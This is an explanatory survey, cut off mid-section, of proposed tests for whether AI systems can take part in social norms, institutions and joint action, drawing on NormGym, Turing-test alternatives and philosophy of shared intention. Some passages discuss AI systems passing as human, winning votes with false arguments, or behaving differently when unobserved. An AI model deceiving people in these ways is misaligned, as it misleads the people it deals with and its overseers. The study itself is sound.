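# Tests for whether AI systems can take part in social norms and shared institutions

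## What taking part in norms and institutions means

Social norms are a group's standards, mostly unwritten, for acceptable behaviour. Institutions, such as courts, professions and money, are lasting sets of shared rules and roles. People grow up inside both and usually take part without thinking about it. AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) are now moving into jobs where norms and institutions matter. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists self-driving cars, remote AI workers and moderators of organisational rules as examples. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed tests of whether such systems can take part in norms and institutions as a person would.

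How people take part in norms is easiest to see in a newcomer. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a staff member's first day in a care home. Nobody has written down where to walk in the common room without disturbing the residents, when someone may change the television channel, or how people line up for snacks. The newcomer learns these norms by watching others, making some mistakes and noticing how people react.

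A single shift in that home calls for at least five abilities. The first is acting jointly. When two assistants lift a resident from bed to chair and one lets go halfway to answer her phone, the other has grounds for complaint. The second is following a norm one already knows, as the new assistant does when she knocks before entering a bedroom. The third is learning a new norm, such as the television rule. The fourth is enforcing a norm on someone else, as she does when she frowns at a colleague for talking about a resident as if he were not in the room. The fifth is recognising roles and authority. She accepts that the nurse in charge may reschedule the medicines and that a visiting cousin may not, even if the cousin is the better nurse.

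These abilities don't always occur together. A retired nurse visiting a ward knows the general norms of care but none of the local ones. A shy assistant may learn every rule in the building and never correct anyone who breaks them. The abilities are still linked. *I Know I Should*, by Leibo, Levine and colleagues for a 2025 symposium on norms, includes experiments supporting the idea that acting together by itself creates a sense of commitment, and that norms may grow out of that commitment. But a test of one ability is weak evidence about the other four, and most tests cover only one or two.

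### Norms and the things that resemble them

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, finds that the social sciences roughly share a definition of a social norm as behaviour that a group collectively approves or disapproves of, with sanctions for violations. A sanction is any reaction that leaves the violator worse off, such as a fine or silence at lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) also counts body language, gossip and ostracism as enforcement. According to this entry, a newcomer to a community has to work out which behaviour falls under a norm, what the rule is, whom it binds and when, and what follows from breaking it.

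People who only see or hear of a sanction also learn from it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The friend learns something about what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister never hears the remark.

People can break a norm but not a physical constraint. For example, staff may leave a certain door for residents to use, but unlike a locked door, it won't stop someone who doesn't know or care about that convention. In Li and colleagues' simulated cafés and shops, a character can step onto forbidden ground, but is then marked with a red cross for one turn. An agent therefore learns nothing about the norm by learning only which moves are possible.

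Habits are hard to tell from norms because both can produce the same behaviour. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart observed that everyone in a group may drink tea at breakfast without any rule requiring it, whereas chess players criticise a player who moves the queen wrongly and accept such criticism themselves. *Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson, 2011) uses Hart's example to argue that no regularity of behaviour, however universal, amounts to a norm. All Australians breathe, for example, but not because of a norm. The evidence for a norm is how people react when someone deviates from it, so an observer has no such evidence when everyone complies. Bicchieri also notes that some people have absorbed a norm so thoroughly that guilt takes the place of punishment.

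AI systems mostly receive written instructions. An instruction can exist with no norm behind it, like a page of a staff handbook that nobody has enforced for years. More often, the norms cover more than the written rules do. Bicchieri writes that employment contracts regulate a job formally, but concern for reputation usually influences people more, and the penalties, such as blacklisting and gossip, are informal. Some norms are very hard to write down at all. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call these implicit, and give the example of how far to stand from someone in conversation. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI agents in democracies, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell add that nobody could write instructions complete enough to settle every such choice in advance, so an agent working alone for days will have to work out the norms as it goes.

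A convention, in the standard sense set by the philosopher David Lewis, is a shared solution to a coordination problem. Drivers, for example, want to keep to the same side of the road but care little which side it is. Bicchieri separates conventions from norms by whom a deviation harms. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands looks odd but harms only themselves, while someone who dodges a common duty leaves others worse off and gives them a reason to react. Philosophers disagree about how sharp this distinction is. Lewis thought that any convention is also a socially enforced norm. Southwood and Eriksson disagree, arguing that a convention ends once people stop following it, whereas a norm can survive widespread violation as long as people still accept it and hold one another to account. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues locate the convention in the sanctioning itself. In their account,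 behaviour becomes normative when people who are mostly strangers conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. All three accounts imply similar work for a tester, because in each of them people's responses to a deviation are informative.

Institutions combine many norms with roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* quotes a typical sociological definition of an institution as a complex of positions, roles, norms and values that organises fairly stable patterns of activity. Its examples include the family, universities and legal systems. A queue is about as small as an institution gets. It has a rule and places, and it outlasts the people standing in it. Roles can make the same act right for one person and wrong for another. For example, a judge may silence a litigant, but not the other way round. The judge has this power only because the group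 accepts it, and philosophers call such a power a status function.

### Able to, did once, does unwatched

If the new assistant changes the channel at the wrong moment on her third day, she may not have learned the rule, or she may have learned it but misheard a resident. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying capacity competence and its expression on one occasion performance. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a child who does not follow the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands false beliefs. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can fail the same kind of test because it cannot answer in the required format.

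A single pass or failure is weak evidence about whether a system has a capacity. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that evaluators often treat a good benchmark score as competence and a bad one as its absence. Van Duijn and colleagues use "anthropomorphism" for seeing human-like capacities in a machine too readily. They call the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal. It means dismissing a capacity because it does not look human, or holding the machine to a standard that people would not meet. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) rightly holds that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out a capacity. That argument does not apply to a system that keeps failing after the tester has changed the wording, format and setting.

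Compliance means keeping to the community's standards even where a violation would go unpunished, as when a care assistant follows them on a night shift with no colleague around. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell trace the idea to Adam Smith, who held that a moral person avoids deserving blame, even for things nobody will blame them for. They distinguish compliance from normative competence, the ability to recognise which behaviour a community punishes and adjust to it. A good confidence trickster is competent without being compliant, while a well-meaning newcomer may be compliant but not yet competent.

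Separating the ability to follow norms from the motive to follow them is useful for testing, because the two call for different experiments. In *NormGym*, every violation brings an immediate public penalty, so a high score cannot show what a system would do if the penalties stopped. To find that out, the tester has to observe the system while giving it every reason to think it is unobserved. Not everyone makes this separation. Leibo, Levine and colleagues include motive in their description of competence with norms, which they describe as sensing the appropriate thing to do and caring enough to do it.

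### What a test consists of

Nobody can observe a capacity directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example: policymakers care about a system's result on any particular benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score) only as a sign of whether the system can do mathematics. Psychologists have the same difficulty with personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their term "construct validity", the degree to which a score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure.

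A test that supports such a claim has four parts:

- a criterion, which states what would count as having the ability;
- an observable sign of it, which someone can record;
- a comparison, which rules out other ways of producing the same sign;
- an inference from the record to the capacity, which should reach no further than the comparisons allow.

*NormGym* tests whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar norm from other agents' behaviour and from sanctions. It measures joint success, which means that the agent finishes its whole task without any violations. Li and colleagues also tested alternative explanations for the results. An agent might avoid violations by luck, so they designed the trials so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A planning program with no access to the norm finished every task but never achieved joint success. A model might also understand the norm but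 fail because it moves badly. In environments it had trained in, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% joint success when it had to discover the norm and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the norm.

Copying is the hardest explanation to rule out. Li and colleagues gave the background characters an extra, unpunished behaviour unrelated to the norm, then retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had handled perfectly. It stayed perfect on six and never mistook the irrelevant behaviour for the norm. This is evidence against plain imitation, but the sample was small and favoured the model, because it included only norms the model had already handled perfectly. The inference is also limited because the norms never changed and the other characters followed scripts, which made the test more orderly than a real common room.

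Many benchmarks are not built with such care. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

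Problems in testing normative competence tend to start with how it is defined. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), test-builders need to turn a loose background concept into a definite one before they design anything, and different groups have defined "normative competence" in different ways. *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark built on scenes from a first-person view, requires a model to choose the right action and to identify the relevant facts and the reasons that support its choice. *Reading the Room* (2026) places a newcomer in a debating community where only those who keep a hidden norm can see the others' reasoning. A model could do well at justifying its actions and badly at discovering hidden norms, and both results would count as measures of normative competence.

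### Behaving like a participant, being one, being admitted as one

Tests of this kind measure whether a system behaves like a participant. Even if a system passed all of them, people could still disagree about whether it is one, because they may disagree about what being a participant requires. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation cannot be responsive to norms at all, because responsiveness requires an architecture that can treat some boundaries as categorical and suspend its own processing. On that view, even a perfect score would not change that conclusion. Someone who thinks that taking part consists in having the right dispositions across enough situations would want only more and harder tests. Behavioural results alone cannot settle whether the criterion should be conduct or inner workings.

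Admitting an AI system as a participant is a practical decision, and societies have often made similar ones without first settling what the candidate is. Companies can sign contracts, though few people think they have minds, and courts kept women off juries for centuries even though women were plainly able to serve. Admission also depends on things that ability tests don't cover, such as who is liable when something goes wrong and who can revoke the status.

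Taking part can also be partial, in that an agent could help enforce rules it had no say in making. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law, because people would otherwise have less reason to behave well as machines replace the people they deal with. But they want people to keep the power to decide what the norms are.

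## Tests in which people judge the machine as a participant

### From imitation to participation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed letting a person judge a machine by its conversation. He wanted to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with something people could try out. His imitation game starts with a man and a woman who answer an interrogator's written questions from out of sight. The interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. A machine then takes the man's place.

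*Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) describes two readings of that last step. On the usual reading, which most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator knows that one player is a person and the other a machine, and has to say which is which. The machine passes if it fools interrogators often enough, with 30% of the time as a modest threshold. On Susan Sterrett's reading, the interrogator is still looking for the woman, so the machine has the same task as the man it replaced. Pantsar prefers Sterrett's version as the fairer one, because in the usual version the machine has to impersonate someone while the person only has to be themselves.

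In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of its interrogators. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave them a reason to excuse its odd answers. Few researchers concluded that it was intelligent. Pantsar blames the test's focus on deception, which is a poor sign of intelligence. Many birds lure predators away by acting injured, and biologists usually attribute this to instinct. An intelligent machine could also fail the test because nobody had taught it to pose as a person.

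Other critics had different reasons for moving on from the Turing test. Kennedy and Phillips (2023), in *The Participation Game*, agreed with philosophers who hold that a machine could pass without understanding anything. They added that many people already thought chatbots had passed. UCSB, Phillips's university, now states that modern systems have. Albert, Housley and colleagues (2024), in *The Conversational Action Test*, objected that a verdict of "human" does not explain how the machine got it. ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist, succeeded largely by swapping pronouns, such as "your" for "my", within a question-and-answer format. A longer or harder test would not explain such a success any better.

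The proposed alternatives still rely on people's responses, but the machine has to do something with those people besides answer an interrogator.

### The Durkheim test

Susan Leigh Star, an American sociologist who did fieldwork among AI researchers, proposed such a test in 1989. Her chapter *The Structure of Ill-Structured Solutions* was reprinted in 2015 and also appears in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), a German collection of her work. She named the test after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who argued that some facts about societies do not reduce to facts about individuals. For example, treating each suicide as a separate case of illness cannot explain why suicide rates differ from place to place.

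Star thought Turing had imagined a closed world, in which individuals run the test and have no doubt about what a valid result looks like. In a real workplace, information reaches people at different times, nobody sees the whole system, and people disagree about what it should do. She concluded that testing one part of such a system gives unreliable results and that testing all of it is impossible.

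Star's alternative was to follow a community as it designs, accepts, uses and changes a system in real time. The system's intelligence would then be its usefulness for the community's work and its ability to change, accommodate different points of view and improve communication between them. The community would judge the system and would have to be involved from the design stage, because Star thought a test of the finished product would come too late.

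Suppose the staff of the care home adopt an AI system that draws up the shift rota. The nurses want a qualified person on every shift, the assistants want to collect their children from school, and the manager wants less overtime. The system does well on Star's test if they all keep using it, can change it when their needs change, and understand one another's constraints better as a result. It does badly if the assistants go back to swapping shifts on paper.

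The staff don't have to agree on what makes a good rota. Star found that scientists work together successfully even when they have different aims and lack good models of one another's work. They do this using what she called boundary objects, which are flexible enough to suit each group's purposes and stable enough for every group to recognise. A standard form is one example, and the rota could be another.

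Star did not set a pass mark for the test or report any trial of it. Sebastian Gießmann, who co-edited the German collection, writes there that she hardly developed the test's criteria. But he had proposed in *Der Durkheim-Test* (2015) that it be revived to study how people work with technical media.

A bigger problem for judging participation is that people also accept useful tools. An office may reorganise its day around email without anyone regarding email as a colleague. Star's test can show that a system has a place in a community's work, but not that people treat it as a participant. To find that out, a tester would also have to record how people react when the system gets something wrong, including whether they reproach it or just call a technician.

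### The Community-based Intelligence Test

Pantsar also places the machine in a community, but keeps Turing's idea of hiding what it is. In his Community-based Intelligence Test, the testers introduce an AI system into an existing online group in the way a new human member would join. The system then communicates with the members for as long as the testers think sufficient. The members learn only at the end that they have been judges, and the testers then find out whether anyone realised it was a machine.

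Keeping the members unaware that a machine is present avoids a bias, because interrogators who know about the machine tend to mistake people for machines more often than they mistake machines for people. For the same reason, Pantsar does not want testers to ask at the end whether a particular member was a computer. If several newcomers joined together, the testers reveal that one was a machine and ask which. The system passes if the members pick it out no more often than an agreed threshold. If the system was the only newcomer, the members rate the intelligence of various participants, including the system, and it passes if its rating is no lower than the others'.

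Pantsar's main example is mathematics. An AI system would write papers containing proofs, circulate them and discuss them with other mathematicians. It would pass if it contributed actively for a couple of years without anyone detecting that it was an AI. Passing would support a claim only about its mathematical intelligence.

This design still involves some deception, since the testers may have to invent a name, an email address and perhaps a university post. Pantsar accepts this but wants the system to behave honestly. Its developers should train it to do good mathematics, as its colleagues try to do, and not to pass as human. If someone asked whether it was a computer, it would say yes. Pantsar counts being asked as a failure, because the question shows that the member was suspicious. In a group whose members routinely suspect one another of using AI, people would also fail under that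 rule.

The pass criterion also fits participation less well than it fits intelligence. A machine that posts rarely and blandly could go undetected for years while contributing nothing, which is why Pantsar asks for active contribution. It is harder to fix the opposite error, in which a machine that is a valued colleague fails because its writing style gives it away. Being identified as a machine doesn't show that it lacks knowledge of the group's norms, just as a new care assistant still knows the norms of the common room after her colleagues find out where she came from.

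Nobody has run this test. Pantsar described it as theoretical, with no plans to carry it out. Before anyone tried it, Pantsar wanted people to examine the ethics of the false identity and the possible damage to the community.

### The Participation Game

Kennedy and Phillips's Participation Game adapts the parlour game Categories, which has a variant called Scattergories. The Participation Game has four to six players, including at least one AI system, and everyone knows from the start which players are human. The players draw a letter at random and race to write down a word beginning with it for each of a dozen or so categories. They then compare lists and challenge one another's words, settling each dispute by majority vote. An approved word scores two points if nobody else wrote it and one if somebody did, and a rejected word scores nothing. Play continues for a set time, such as half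 an hour, or until someone reaches a target, such as 21 points.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo play against an AI system, that the letter is F, and that there are only four categories. After the arguments, the scores might look like this:

| Category | Ana | Ben | Cleo | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | fruit (1) | fruit (1) | fennel (2) | figs (2) |
| Film | *Fargo* (1) | *Frozen* (2) | *Fargo* (1) | *Fantasia* (2) |
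| Fowl | none (0) | fattened goose (0) | none (0) | flamingo (2) |
| Colour | fuchsia (1) | fire-engine red (2) | fuchsia (1) | fog (0) |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Ben objects that a flamingo isn't fowl, a word he uses only for chickens, ducks and geese. The AI system replies that "fowl" used to mean any bird, and Ana and Cleo vote with it. It then objects to Ben's "fattened goose" because, with a suitable adjective, any bird could begin with F. The others agree, and Ben gets no points for it. But they refuse to accept "fog" as a colour, even when the AI system argues that paint makers sell a grey under that name. The AI system wins the round by six points to Ben's five. If the vote on the flamingo had gone the other way, Ben would have won by five to four.

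A flamingo counts as fowl in that room because the players accept that it does. A judge's power to silence a litigant also rests on acceptance, though with far greater consequences. Kennedy and Phillips see such arguments as a small model of how societies make the categories they live by, drawing on the philosopher John Searle, who held that obligations, rights and permissions depend on language. They want to know whether a machine can influence people who know it is a machine, and they don't claim that a winning machine thinks or understands. They suggest starting with typed chat and moving through audio, video and virtual reality to humanoid robots, because people also persuade through tone of voice and gesture.

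However, a system with a large vocabulary could win in one round without persuading anyone, because a rare but unobjectionable word in each of the twelve categories would earn 24 points, more than the target of 21. Counting only disputed words would help. The judges are also rivals, so each gains by voting down a good word, and players might find it easiest to gang up on the machine. Kennedy and Phillips reported no trial, so nobody knows how much either problem would matter in practice.

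### The Conversational Action Test

Only Albert and colleagues applied their test to a real system, Google Duplex, which Google launched in 2018 to phone restaurants and hair salons and make bookings. Their method comes from conversation analysis, the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk. They first established how people carry out each step of a routine service call and what counts as completing that step, then looked for the same steps in Duplex's calls. The human recordings included calls to doctors, vets and a university. For Duplex, they had five complete calls and some fragments.

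Analysts judge this test, but much of their evidence comes from the person at the other end of the line, whose replies show how they understood what the caller said. In an ordinary opening, the person who answers greets the caller, often with the name of the business, and the caller returns the greeting and says what the call is about. Duplex did this successfully. When an opening goes wrong, callers often say "hello?" again with a rising tone, which prompts the other person to answer again. Duplex did this too, and each time the staff answered again and the call moved on.

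Callers also tend to say "um" just before giving their reason for calling. Albert and colleagues found that Duplex did the same in several openings, although Google's developers had explained its "ums" as cover for processing delays. The researchers also found some "ums" elsewhere that did not fit the conversation.

Duplex was weakest at repair, the conversation analysts' term for how speakers deal with trouble in hearing or understanding. When a member of staff asked "sorry what day?", Duplex repeated the date as well as the day. In another call, the person answering seems to have heard "Wednesday the seventh" as a request for a table for seven. Duplex corrected the number of people to four but didn't notice that the staff member had missed the date, so the staff member had to ask for it again. Both calls carried on, so Duplex met the basic criterion, but its repairs were less precise than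 people's. This finding is the most relevant to norms, because a newcomer who can't tell exactly what someone is objecting to will find it hard to learn a rule from the objection.

The evidence is limited because Google published most of the recordings and seems to have edited them. *The New York Times* reported that human call-centre workers handled up to a quarter of such calls, so Albert and colleagues had to assume that the voice in Google's recordings was the machine's. Google has since withdrawn Duplex, and the results don't show how well current voice systems would do. The procedure can be reused in any setting where researchers have already studied how people talk. In the last step, researchers judge whether the tested party carries out the practices competently and whether the others treat it as a member. A pass applies to particular actions in a particular setting, and Albert and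 colleagues draw no conclusion from it about the machine's intelligence or humanity.

### Agency as something people attribute

One view of agency implies that asking people to judge a machine would remain useful even if researchers could measure its abilities directly. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) rejects the common assumption in AI research that agency is a property a system has to a greater or lesser degree. They argue that agency depends on whether others treat something as an agent, which includes holding it accountable for what it does. They take this idea from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who call it the "social licensing" of agency. On this view, researchers should study when people start to treat AI systems as agents instead of asking how much agency the systems contain.

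Researchers can observe how people attribute agency. Some languages, such as Samoan, can mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists clues about whom speakers regard as an agent. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment in which people filled in a questionnaire after talking to a chatbot. Some described it as agent-like and others did not. On the attribution view, this disagreement is the finding, whereas if agency were simply a quantity inside the chatbot, one of the groups would have to be wrong.

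This view is convincing for the parts of social life that consist of being accepted by others. Nobody is a club treasurer or a spokesperson unless other people treat them as one, so a group's treatment of a machine can settle whether it holds such a position. The view is much less convincing for abilities. A care assistant who can't tell what annoys the residents doesn't gain that ability because her colleagues think highly of her. Their opinion is evidence about her ability, but it can be mistaken.

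Timaite and Castelle also caution against accepting every attribution of agency. They warn that a company may gain from persuading the public that its product is an agent, because blame for any harm can then shift from the developers to the model. They think regulators could use their account to decide when a system may count as an agent.

### How far to trust the judges

People readily attribute understanding to machines, a tendency known as the Eliza effect after the psychotherapist program. Albert and colleagues describe Lenny, a bot that wastes telemarketers' time. Whenever the caller stops speaking, Lenny plays one of sixteen remarks recorded in the voice of an elderly Australian man. It has no speech recognition, but it regularly passes as human because callers expect a person on the line and make sense of whatever they hear.

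Pantsar replies that communities have their own reasons to weed out incompetent members. That is plausible for mathematicians, who check one another's proofs, but less so for a group that mostly exchanges small talk. Recordings offer better protection because an analyst can separate what the machine contributed from what the caller supplied. Lenny, for instance, occasionally asks whether the caller is still there, which restarts a conversation that has stopped making sense. Recordings also reveal differences between people, such as when mystery shoppers who telephoned a vet's surgery about imaginary pets hesitated over questions that real owners answered fluently.

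A second worry is that these tests reward deception. Pantsar admits that nothing prevents developers from designing a system specifically to pass his test, but trusts that they would have to own up when they published the results. A company with a product to sell might not publish at all. Open identification, as in the Participation Game, removes the incentive to pose as human. It leaves an incentive to persuade by any means, because a false argument that wins the vote scores as well as a sound one. Nobody at Ana's table checked whether "fowl" ever meant any bird. (It did.)

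Acceptance also varies between communities, and it can change while the machine's skill stays the same. Once Duplex began its calls by announcing that it was Google's automated booking service, businesses reportedly started ignoring the calls as spam. Pantsar concedes that his test cannot rule out what he calls "meat chauvinism", the dogma that only biological systems can be intelligent. But he counts variation between communities as a strength, because it allows for different ideas of what intelligence is.

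That is a good reply for norms, because fitting in always means fitting into a particular community, and a machine that passes in one may not pass in the next. It doesn't cover rejection unrelated to conduct, such as the exclusion of women from juries. Tests that count sanctions for particular violations depend less on such opinions. Where people are the judges, the tester could introduce a competent human stranger into the same community. If people receive the stranger just as coldly, their rejection of the machine is no evidence that it behaved badly.

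## When two agents count as acting together

Testers can rely less on opinions about a machine when they can record how partners react to an interruption in shared work. A passer-by often can't tell whether two people walking side by side are walking together. Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, point out that the difference shows when one of them stops to tie a shoelace. They were walking together if the other feels obliged to wait, but probably not in any meaningful way if the other keeps going. Similarly, when the two care assistants lift a resident and the lift goes well, an observer sees only two people pulling at the same moment.

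To test whether two agents are acting together, researchers deliberately disrupt their shared activity and watch how they react. The reactions to look for depend on what counts as acting together, which philosophers and psychologists have defined in different ways.

### Plans that fit together

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman explains joint action in terms of ordinary individual planning. He begins with someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month. The plan leaves open how she will get from the airport to her sister's house, but it still guides what she does now. She has to find the means, such as a plane ticket, and avoid anything incompatible with the plan, such as a ticket to Paris for the same days. She also shouldn't reconsider the plan without new information. If she intends to go but never gets round to buying a ticket, she is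 being irrational.

Bratman argues that the same demands can hold two people together if their intentions have the right content. Suppose that two people mean to travel to Boston together. On his account they share that intention if they meet five conditions:

- Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston, and not merely to go there herself.
- Each intends this to happen partly because the other intends it too, which rules out putting the other in the boot of a car.
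- Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep her intention if the other does, and only if the other does, other things being equal.
- Each is in a position to know all of this about the other.

In the first condition, Bratman avoids circularity by using "travel together" in a thin sense that would also cover two strangers on the same plane. The other conditions make the trip a joint one.

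One objection is that nobody can intend what they don't control, and no traveller controls what her companion does. Bratman answers with the fourth condition. If each traveller knows that the other will carry on as long as she does, each can be confident that her own intention will lead to the trip. They may have this confidence because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they have exchanged promises.

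A test for joint action should check whether each agent helps the other. If one traveller knows that her companion is struggling with her luggage, she has to help or else act irrationally, because her companion's arrival is part of what she intends. Bratman allows that these intentions may be implicit, consisting of dispositions such as being annoyed at oneself after letting the other down. This makes his account easier to test, because an observer can record such reactions without asking anyone to describe their intentions. A kind stranger might also help with a suitcase, so the tester has to compare how the same agent behaves towards someone with whom it is not acting jointly.

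Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together. He leaves open whether agents could also act together through other psychological mechanisms. A machine that met his conditions would therefore count as acting together with others, but one that didn't might still do so through another mechanism.

### Commitments that neither partner can cancel alone

Bratman's travellers need not owe each other anything. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves out the most distinctive feature of acting together. In Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Marta and José are walking to the bank when José suddenly stops. Marta is in a position to demand an explanation, tell him to keep walking and rebuke him for stopping. A bystander who sees him stop is not obviously in that position. According to Gilbert, José owes it to Marta to keep walking.

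Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment. Two people form one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other and both know that this has happened. They are then committed to pursuing a goal as if they were a single agent. Marta has the authority to hold José to the commitment because she helped create it, and neither can cancel it alone because they made it together. Gilbert does not regard the resulting obligation as moral. Two burglars can owe it to each other to do their parts, even though both morally ought to abandon the burglary.

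On this account, if José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have got her agreement first. But Gilbert allows for activities in which the partners understand from the start that anyone may stop. For example, if Patty meets Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks with him for as long as it suits them both, she can simply say that she is stopping. People also usually accept "I can't go on" without argument. To judge whether an agent leaves properly, a tester must therefore establish what the partners agreed about leaving and whether the agent was able to continue.

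Gilbert's criterion suggests testing for commitment by observing whether an agent objects when its partner quits, and whether it asks the partner's permission before quitting itself. In an everyday example from Carpenter (2009), someone who spots more attractive company while having lunch with a friend cannot just leave, at least not without an apology and an excuse.

Bratman accepts that partners often have obligations to each other but denies that acting together requires them. The members of a string quartet adjust to one another because each intends that they play the piece together. They could do this even if they all admired Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and insisted that they owed one another nothing. He also questions whether any obligation arises when one person has coerced or deceived the other into taking part, or when the two are torturing someone.

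Gilbert and Bratman disagree most clearly about partners who are both insincere. Gilbert thinks that Marta and José still have the goal of reaching the bank even if Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway and José plans to complain about his knee. Bratman replies in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* that neither then intends to get to the bank, so their intentions can explain only why the walk breaks down. The agreement may give each grounds to criticise the other, but it doesn't by itself coordinate anything.

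Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, put this kind of case to people outside philosophy. In the first experiment, 92 people recruited online each read one of three stories about Ned and Olive on a hillside. In each story Olive tells a passer-by that "our intention" is to hike to the top. People rated the accuracy of this statement on a five-point scale. The average was 4.56 when both hikers meant it, 2.43 when both had secretly decided to turn back halfway, and 2.86 when they just happened to be climbing the same hill. Ratings of whether the hikers had a commitment were similar, averaging 4.08, 2.43 and 2.89 in the same order. A second experiment with 91 people and simpler wording gave much the same result.

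This counts against Gilbert, because she presents her theory as an account of how ordinary people understand acting together. It is weaker evidence about obligation, because ratings of whether Ned and Olive had an obligation to reach the top did not differ reliably between the stories. The researchers suspected that many people found the word "obligation" too strong for a casual hike.

Surveys also have not settled what a partner must do before quitting a joint activity. Michael and Butterfill describe a 2021 study by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, whose participants thought that a partner should give notice before quitting but did not have to ask permission. The philosopher Löhr objected that the study asked whether people "should" give notice but whether they "have to" ask permission. Many people think they should vote in local elections without thinking they have to. A careful tester would therefore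 record giving notice and asking permission separately.

### Shared goals and imagined agreements

The psychologist Michael Tomasello used these philosophical ideas, under the term shared intentionality, to explain how human cooperation evolved and how children learn to take part in it. Two partners have a joint goal when each wants them to reach it together and both know this. Each then has a role and keeps track of the other's. Tomasello thinks children first learn to share goals with one other person and later extend this to the conventions, norms and institutions of a whole group. If he is right, a test of joint action examines the beginnings of the other abilities needed to take part in norms.

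Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, inferred from this that trying to bring back a partner who stops is a behavioural sign of a joint goal. An agent with a joint goal should do this because it has intentions about its partner's intentions, whereas an agent that merely reacts to its partner's movements has no reason to care why they stop.

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater starts from a different problem, which is how partners settle on a plan without discussing it. If Ana tries to predict what Ben will do, she has to predict what Ben expects her to do, which depends on what she is about to do, and so on without end. In *How could we make a social robot?* (2023), Chater proposes that people avoid this regress by virtual bargaining, in which each person asks what the two of them would agree on if they had time to negotiate. If the answer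 is obvious to both, they each do their part of the imagined agreement.

Chater's main example is an experiment by Misyak and colleagues. Two players face three closed boxes, each hiding either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them both many points. Only the sender knows what each box holds. She can put one token on a box, and the receiver then chooses which boxes to open. With one banana and two scorpions, the sender marks the banana. With two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switch at once to marking the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. The players reverse the token's meaning without ever discussing it. They cannot have worked this out over time with a familiar partner, because the researchers paired them anonymously and at random on every trial.

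The switch depends on what both players know. Senders mark the scorpion much less often if they know that the receiver hasn't been told how many bananas there are. If both know that the receiver can open only one box, there is no longer a reason to mark the scorpion, and senders usually go back to marking a banana. These variations make the game useful as a test, because an agent that had merely memorised "two bananas, mark the scorpion" would go wrong when the receiver could open only one box. But a good score on a version that the developers knew in advance would prove little, since Bundy and colleagues have already built a program that plays this game by virtual bargaining.

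In 2023 Chater doubted that language models were social agents. He thought that they produced text without trying to communicate, and that they had skipped the reasoning that underlies pointing, waving and glancing, and on which human language is built. Part of his evidence was that GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered that the sun has one eye. Errors by such an old model are weak evidence about current ones. His argument that people can cope with communication problems for which they have no earlier examples holds up better. Researchers can test whether a machine can too by inventing new games, although a good result would not settle whether it was trying to communicate.

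### What children do when a partner stops

Developmental psychologists have looked for these signs in children too young to explain what they think they are doing, so their experiments are a useful model for testing machines.

In 2006 Warneken and colleagues tested sixteen children aged 18 months and sixteen aged 24 months on four tasks that each needed two people, with an adult as the partner. In one, someone had to push up a cylinder and hold it while the other took a toy out from the far side. In another, two people made a wooden block jump on a small trampoline that collapsed unless both held it. At set moments the adult stopped for 15 seconds and looked at the child but did not respond.

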